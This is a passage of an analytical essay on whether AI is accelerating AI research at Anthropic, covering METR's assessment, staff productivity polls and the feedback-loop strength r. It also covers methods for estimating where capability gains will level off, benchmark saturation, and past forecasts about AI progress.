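If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives the company a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, the formula gives twice the progress. The extra labour alone would have made progress 46% faster, and the extra compute alone 37% faster. Tadepalli calculates that counting this compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

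Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a gain caused by AI. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was an indirect cause of the whole gain. But a laboratory that could not buy more chips would get only the part that comes from labour, which is the part that matters for a software intelligence explosion.

METR's full analysis estimated how much of the acceleration came from compute, data and algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell how far METR's 80% figure already accounts for Tadepalli's objection. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

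### Did Anthropic only catch up?

Progress across the industry had already accelerated once, in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. The highest score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index then began to rise about twice as fast. It has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear second acceleration in Epoch AI's figures to September 2026.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread by a pseudonymous blogger, separates this trend by developer. The acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's continued to improve at their earlier rate. Anthropic's rate then roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in the public index even without the company's own version. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice.

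nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited later than OpenAI from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI research assistants, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. A doubling is therefore possible without them, and Anthropic could have caught up by adopting a method that already worked elsewhere.

This is a serious alternative explanation for the events of late 2025, and it is compatible with METR's view that other causes mattered then. It is less clear whether it explains all of 2026. A new training method should make the trend steeper until its slope eventually levels off or falls, while growing help from AI should keep making it steeper. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI's trend should also steepen again as its researchers use more agents.

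### What the staff report

Anthropic's employees believe AI helps them far more than the index implies. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

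METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in a review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative.

A twelvefold productivity gain fits poorly with the other evidence. The formula that Tadepalli uses implies that, if compute stayed the same, such a gain would make software progress 3.9 times as fast, while a 3.5-fold gain would be enough to double the pace. Either the staff overestimate their productivity, or additional labour now achieves much less than the formula assumes. If the second explanation is right, the polls would be evidence of steeply diminishing returns.

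Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* made a similar argument in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's reported gain was fourfold. It estimated that speeding up labour fourfold would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, and guessed that the actual speed-up in labour was only about 1.55-fold.

The amount of code merged is a less subjective measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, tried several economic models, and all of them implied that researchers had become more than twice as productive. This conclusion assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no longer than it needs to be, and others at METR disagree with it.

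### How much research AI does

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research is automated. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old pace, the research would take 74% as long, making it at most 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to help a great deal with the work that people lead, which is consistent with what the staff told METR.

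thezvi quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such an extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first quarter. It could easily be harder, since laboratories have good reason to hand over the easiest work first.

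OpenAI and Google have published a more direct measure, the success rate of AI on tasks that their own employees give it. Naam estimates from these data that AI completes 80% of tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Time horizons inferred from scores on the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

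Some of the gap was predictable, because METR's timings come from people with general skills, and an expert on a particular program might finish the same task up to ten times as fast. Naam attributes much of the rest to benchmarks that favour tidy tasks with answers that a computer can check. He also finds that the horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts predicted.

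These data are better evidence than a benchmark about ordinary research work, but they can understate progress because researchers may give AI harder problems as it improves, even if the problems would take a person just as long. Short horizons are also compatible with a large speed-up. An assistant that fails one time in five can still save a researcher hours a day if its mistakes are quick to spot, although it could not run a long project alone.

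### Bottlenecks and Anthropic's threshold

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It also did not observe strong diminishing returns, and sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. METR is not confident in this assessment, which changed several times as METR received more detailed information.

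Returns could be diminishing moderately even if there is no bottleneck, because a company can make up for them by spending more. The public version leaves out details such as how quickly Anthropic would have to increase its spending.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which Redwood Research describes as a twofold speed-up. Anthropic disclosed in the amended filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, according to Hyperdimensional. On METR's central figures, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, slightly below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed it.

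METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR also thinks Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration at the time.

### Faster progress with r below 1

The doubled pace may reflect faster growth in research input, so it does not show that r is above 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose r is 0.7. If research input triples every year, software becomes about 2.2 times as efficient each year. If research input grows ninefold a year instead, software becomes about 4.7 times as efficient each year, which is twice the logarithmic growth rate with the same r.

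A single jump in research input can have the same effect for a while. If AI assistants suddenly doubled the effective research effort without duplicating work, the rate of progress would immediately double. But if r was 0.7 and effort then stayed constant, it would fall back to its old level once software had become 1.6 times as efficient.

METR's figures also fit a feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself. If AI has raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 times its old rate to 2 times, then 1/(1 − f) is about 1.7, and the loop's strength f is about 0.4. That is higher than Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 but well below the 1 needed for a self-sustaining loop. But the calculation assumes that the effect has had time to settle. A stronger loop in its early stages could also have doubled the pace so far, so the figures do not rule out an r above 1.

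METR saw data that would help researchers estimate r, including algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on agents, but the public cannot use most of it. The capabilities index is a poor substitute because it also rises when Anthropic trains larger models with the same methods.

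## How can one estimate where gains will stop before they do?

METR saw no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months, but that doesn't show where progress will level off. Analysts can try to estimate that point by fitting a curve with a ceiling, by reasoning from known limits, or by comparing the cost of research with the cost of compute. They also have to check whether a flattening score reflects a limit of the models or only of the test. None of these methods has reliably located a ceiling in advance, though some can rule out ceilings that are too low.

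### Fitting a curve with a ceiling

The usual choice is the logistic curve, an S-curve on which growth is exponential at first and slows as the level, y, approaches a ceiling, K:

growth rate = g × (1 − y/K)

Here g is the initial growth rate. At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 10%, and the level is only 10% below the initial exponential trend. Detecting such a small gap takes many measurements because models scatter around any trend. The table assumes a typical scatter of about 30%, an initial doubling time of six months, and an analyst who knows the early trend exactly.

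| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall below the early trend | Models needed to detect it | Time left until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | About 130 | 25 months |
| 10% | 10% | About 30 | 19 months |
| 25% | 25% | About 5 | 10 months |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | None |

With data from only a handful of models, one can't estimate the ceiling until only one or two doublings remain. Kwa and colleagues had 12 leading models when they first measured time horizons. They chose an exponential curve partly because a curve with more parameters would probably have overfitted the data. Without signs of levelling off, they considered it "essentially impossible to predict" whether or when a plateau would come.

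*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models, the latest from November 2025, and found that the curve's steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling. At the time, METR estimated time horizons of about an hour and a half for o3, from April 2025, and a little over two hours for GPT-5, from August, so the fitted ceiling must have been roughly three to four and a half hours.

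METR later measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, the same month as the paper. METR had expanded its task set in the meantime, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by about half, but that is too little to explain the difference. The original exponential trend was also too low, since doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour would have given about 3.3 hours by then.

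The low error that made the logistic curve look convincing came partly from how it was fitted. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues chose the curve's three parameters to minimise this error. METR used two parameters and fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives early models as much weight as recent ones.

Ge and colleagues also tried a model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattens. Its error was 204, against 2,875 with exponential curves for both parts, and they take this as support for the S-curves. But the exponential version includes METR's simple curve as a special case, and that curve had an error of only 340, so much of the gap must come from the fitting procedure rather than the shape of the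 curves. They acknowledge that these comparisons are unfair, and they mainly wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile.

Their more useful result is a proof that a product of S-curves, each starting later than the one before, can keep growing rapidly until the last one flattens. A good exponential fit may therefore describe a series of separate breakthroughs, and we can't use it to predict whether another will arrive in time. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) adds S-curves together instead of multiplying them, gives each its own ceiling, and calculates confidence intervals. These intervals can't account for a wave of progress that hasn't begun, so the combined ceiling applies only to known methods.

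### Reporting a range of ceilings

Many ceilings usually fit the data, so a forecaster should report all of them. To find them, the forecaster fixes the ceiling at one value, fits the rest of the curve as closely as possible, and records the error. The forecaster repeats this for other values, including no ceiling, and keeps every ceiling that fits nearly as well as the best.

Suppose the latest models have an average time horizon of 12 hours, which is 10% below the early exponential trend. The 95% interval for this shortfall runs from 30% below the trend to 10% above it. On a logistic curve, the ceiling is the current level divided by the fractional shortfall, so the best estimate is 12 / 0.10 = 120 hours. A 30% shortfall gives the lowest plausible ceiling, 40 hours. There is no highest plausible ceiling, because the models may not have fallen below the trend at all. The data therefore support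 a ceiling of at least 40 hours, if there is one, but are too imprecise to place it at 120 hours.

The shape of the curve can matter even more than the noise. On a Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, the growth rate falls by the same amount each time capability doubles. If the growth rate falls by 10% while capability rises tenfold, the ceiling is about nine times the current level on a logistic curve but a billion times on a Gompertz curve. Nobody has a good theoretical reason to prefer one of these shapes for AI, so a range based on a single shape is too narrow.

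### Testing for a break in the trend

A slowdown is easier to detect than a ceiling. To detect one, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores, then two lines that meet at a chosen date, and tests whether the two lines fit better by more than chance would explain. For capability measures that grow exponentially, the analyst fits the lines to the logarithms of the measures.

An analyst who tries every possible break date and keeps the best one will often find a break in pure noise, so the test needs a stricter threshold. For a change in a single coefficient, the test statistic must exceed about 3.8 at the standard 5% level if the analyst picked the date in advance, and nearly 9 if the analyst searched for it. The date also affects the size of the apparent change, as it did in Anthropic's estimates of its own acceleration.

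Suppose a laboratory releases a model every three months, and its scores rise by 15 points a year, with a typical scatter of 3 points, until the rate halves. The slowdown would typically become statistically significant after three releases if the analyst had named its starting date beforehand, and after four if not. This assumes the analyst knows the old trend exactly, so detection would take longer with a short history.

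The most common mistake is to treat a break in the trend as a ceiling, when progress could continue at the slower rate indefinitely. The analyst should also repeat the test with compute or research spending on the horizontal axis instead of time, in case the budget caused the break.

### How predictable is text?

In principle, limits from information theory avoid the problem of extrapolation. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter in English text and used their guesses to estimate its entropy, or average unpredictability. His estimate was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The two fitted values of Chinchilla's irreducible loss, 1.69 and 1.82, are equivalent to about 0.5 to 0.65 bits per character, assuming four to five characters per token.

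The rough agreement is encouraging, but Shannon used text without punctuation, and the lower end of his range strictly applies only to an ideal guesser. Every real predictor, human or machine, gives an upper limit on the entropy, because an ideal one would do at least as well. We have no equally firm lower limit, because text that no existing model can predict might still follow a pattern that nobody has found.

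Genewein and colleagues discuss AIXI, a mathematical description of the best possible general learner. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and gives more weight to simpler ones. Its prediction method needs the least data on average across all computable worlds, weighted the same way. But no computer can run AIXI exactly, so we can't measure how far current models fall short of it.

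### The brain and the distance to software limits

The human brain is an example of a learner that needs much less data than current AI models. Davidson and Houlden count a billion data points in 30 years of human learning, one per second, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. The ratio of 15,000 is only a loose comparison because a second of human experience contains much more than one token, but people do become experts after reading far fewer than trillions of words.

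Davidson and Houlden use the brain to estimate how far AI software is from its limits. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 30 years of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume developers will use 10²⁸ FLOP, four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more, to train the first AI that can fully automate AI research. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

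They then list ways in which a learner could improve on the brain. The last column gives the main weakness of each step.

| Possible improvement | Gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Enough training data for the brain's size | 10–100,000× | Applies the Chinchilla law to a brain |
| Only relevant material | 3–10× | Specialised learning may depend on general learning |
| Better teaching material | 3–300× | The upper value is far above measured gains |
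| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3–100× | AI already avoids many of them |
| Going beyond the ablest people | 3–10× | Relies on a rough conversion from IQ to compute |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30× | No direct measurement |
| Better coordination | 3–10× | Helps groups rather than the training of one model |

The low values multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high values to about 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the 14 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

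The largest step in the estimate is also the weakest. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but only 10⁹ data points, whereas the Chinchilla law puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. If the law applied to the brain, balancing the two better would achieve the same loss with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute. The refitted law gives a similar reduction, but it also implies that a model with about 290 million parameters, only about twice the size of the smallest GPT-2, would match a human brain after training on 7 billion tokens of text. Davidson and Houlden warn that the brain may scale quite differently, and this result is a good reason to think that it does.

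Removing that step reduces the range for improvements on the brain from 4–14 to about 3–9 orders of magnitude. The total would then be 5 to 15, not much lower than before, because Davidson and Houlden had already cut the upper end. But the other steps are also uncertain. The estimate includes a 300-fold gain from better teaching material, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute only about a threefold gain to better data in their reconstruction. Current AI can share parameters across a network and update all of them together, which brains can't do, yet on this estimate it still needs 10,000 times as much compute as the brain to learn. We don't know whether a single system could combine those advantages with whatever makes the brain efficient.

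The gap between AI and the brain is better supported because brains exist. But the calculation covers only one lifetime and leaves out the evolution that produced the brain's design. The design may be compact, since the genome contains at most about a billion bits, but it took evolution an extremely long time to produce. Researchers might need a great many experiments to find an equally good one.

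Davidson and Houlden equate 6 to 16 orders of magnitude with 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress, because effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If efficiency alone grew threefold a year, the same gain would take 13 to 34 years. They note that gains this large would far exceed any on record. The best example they cite is a hundredfold gain in three years. They also cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

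### Limits from physics

Physics sets firm limits on computation, but most are too far from current hardware to help estimate where gains will stop. Genewein and colleagues list several, including Landauer's principle, which puts the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An Nvidia H100 chip uses around 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation at full speed. If each operation erased 30 bits, the chip would use about 8 million times the minimum. Closing that gap would take nearly 40 years if energy efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use even less energy.

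Practical constraints will probably matter before physical limits do. Genewein and colleagues note that moving data between memory and processors, or between thousands of chips, can take up a growing share of the time as models get larger. They also note that one can rarely tell from physical limits whether a particular capability is possible.

### What a proven lower bound can rule out

For some problems, mathematicians can prove that no better solution exists. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528, so his could be shortened by less than 0.01%. In May 2004 they proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest possible. Without that proof, 14 months with no shorter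 route could have meant either that none existed or that nobody had found one yet.

A similar proof shows that any method that sorts a million items by comparing pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard method, needs at most about 19 million, so better algorithms of this kind can save only about 2.5%. But the proof does not apply to programs that sort numbers by their digits, without comparing pairs. Before treating a lower bound as a limit on progress, an analyst has to check that researchers can't avoid its assumptions.

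Many lower bounds are also too weak to be useful. AI systems spend most of their compute multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), but nobody has proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices requires much more than n² steps, roughly the work of reading them. The methods in common use take close to n³ steps, which at n = 10,000 is about 10,000 times as many.

Some widely used limits rest on unproven assumptions. The exponential-time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis is that every method needs a number of steps that grows as 2^(cn), for some c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), hundreds of studies rely on the hypothesis, and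 the two researchers who proposed it are helping to organise an independent review. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) says it is safe to assume the hypothesis is false, although the post's author had not checked the proof.

If the proof holds, researchers will have to reconsider every limit that depended on the hypothesis, but the practical gain could still be tiny. OpenAI's method replaces cn in the exponent with a multiple of n × log log n / √(log n). If we ignore the unknown multiple and use base-2 logarithms, this expression falls to half of n only when the problem has 2²⁵⁶ variables, a number with 78 digits. Genewein and colleagues also point out that approximate methods may solve ordinary examples of a problem well even when its worst case is extremely hard.

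### When does research stop paying?

A laboratory can stop improving its software long before it reaches any technical limit, because research is no longer worth funding once another dollar spent on it adds less effective compute than a dollar spent on chips. This rule compares research of any kind with extra compute, whereas METR's expenditure horizon compares agents with people.

Suppose a laboratory plans to spend $2 billion on compute. Adding 1% to that compute would cost $20 million, so a 1% gain in efficiency is worth up to $20 million. Suppose also that the first such gain costs $5 million in research. If idea difficulty (β) is 1, the cost doubles every time efficiency doubles, so it reaches $20 million once software is four times as efficient. After that, the laboratory should buy more compute instead, because it costs less than the research needed for an equal gain.

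AI moves this stopping point by making research cheaper. The table shows how efficient the software would be at the point where more research was no longer worth its cost, assuming no work is duplicated.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1% gain costs $5 million | 16× | 4× | 2× |
| AI cuts research costs to a quarter | 256× | 16× | 4× |
| Research costs stay the same, but the compute budget rises to $8 billion | 256× | 16× | 4× |

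If β is 1, the laboratory would spend $1.5 billion on research before stopping in the first case and almost $1.9 billion in the second, so cheaper research can increase total research spending. A larger compute budget affects the stopping point in the same way, because each percentage gain saves more money.

However, AI may be able to cut only part of the cost. If half of the original $5 million pays for chips to run experiments, even free labour would lower the cost only to $2.5 million. With β at 1, research would then stop paying for itself at 8 times the original efficiency instead of 16.

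How much a training speedup is worth depends on how much compute it applies to. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people spend about $2,500 to make training 1% faster, but each run uses only about 50 cents of chip time at $2.50 per chip-hour, so the gain would pay for itself only after about 500,000 runs. If the same improvement worked on a $1 billion training run, it would save $10 million.

This method needs the cost of the next improvement, but outsiders usually know only the average cost of past ones. When costs are rising, that average is too low, so research looks profitable for too long. An analyst who counts only this year's compute savings will make the opposite mistake, because a better method can keep saving money for years. A company might also stop research that would still benefit the industry, because competitors may copy its methods.

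Progress ends only when neither research nor compute brings in enough money to justify its cost. Genewein and colleagues point out that this depends on AI revenue, which is hard to predict and changes as models improve.

### A full benchmark or a real plateau?

Benchmark scores can stop rising because models have stopped improving or because models already answer nearly all the valid questions correctly. Errors in the answer key lower the practical maximum below 100%. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error. A perfect model that disagreed with every faulty answer would score 93.5%.

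Suppose a model improves from 90% to 92% on this test, and faulty questions account for 6.5 points of its errors at both scores. Its errors on valid questions fell by more than half, from 3.5 points to 1.5, while its total errors fell by only a fifth, from 10 points to 8.

Curve fitting can't reliably find this maximum either. The S-curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to MMLU levels off at 80%, but OpenAI had already reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023.

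To tell a saturated test from a real plateau in ability, an analyst can have experts check the questions that the best models still get wrong. If most of those questions are faulty or ambiguous, the test is nearly saturated. The analyst can also compare the same models on a harder test of the same skill. If scores are still rising on the harder test, the models have not reached a plateau. A real plateau is more likely if scores have stopped rising on several sound tests that leave plenty of room for improvement.

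Replacing a test on which models already score near the maximum can make progress look faster than it is, because developers of new tests often keep only questions that current models get wrong. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each candidate question correctly on any attempt, and the developers discard every question it gets right on its first attempt. Its score on the remaining questions starts at zero, but it will score about 30% on a second attempt without further training. The developers should therefore measure the starting score with a new attempt.

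METR's time horizon has no maximum, but a chart of it may stop near 16 hours only because METR has run out of suitable tasks.

### Past claims of a wall

Some early warnings that AI had reached a limit were right about the methods of the time. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple one-layer networks could not compute certain functions. Networks with more layers can compute them, but many readers took the proof as a limit on neural networks in general. In 1973 James Lighthill warned the British government that many AI methods failed on realistic problems because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. His warning held up better, since progress on general AI remained slow for years.

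In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and GPT-4 in March 2023. Marcus argued mainly that deep learning was unreliable and poor at reasoning, and unreliability is still a problem. But the title was a bad guide to how much more developers could gain from the same general approach.

The reports of late 2024 had better evidence. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and since left, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

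These reports were largely right that developers were getting less than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. They were a poor guide to AI progress as a whole, because OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model that September, and anyone tracking only pretraining would have missed the gains that followed. Ge and colleagues describe the same sequence, with many researchers seeing a plateau before reasoning brought a second wave of gains.

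Two years later, AI was contributing to some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude's help. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified it. Because a computer can check a proof, the result is weaker evidence about work that is hard to score.

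### Forecasts that were too fast or too slow

Predictions of rapid progress have often failed too. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists, whose work involves much more than the image recognition he based his prediction on.

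Recent forecasts of AI test results have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned one-year forecasts for four AI benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, and Chinchilla scored 67.5%. However, image classifiers improved more slowly than the median forecast at resisting pictures designed to fool them.
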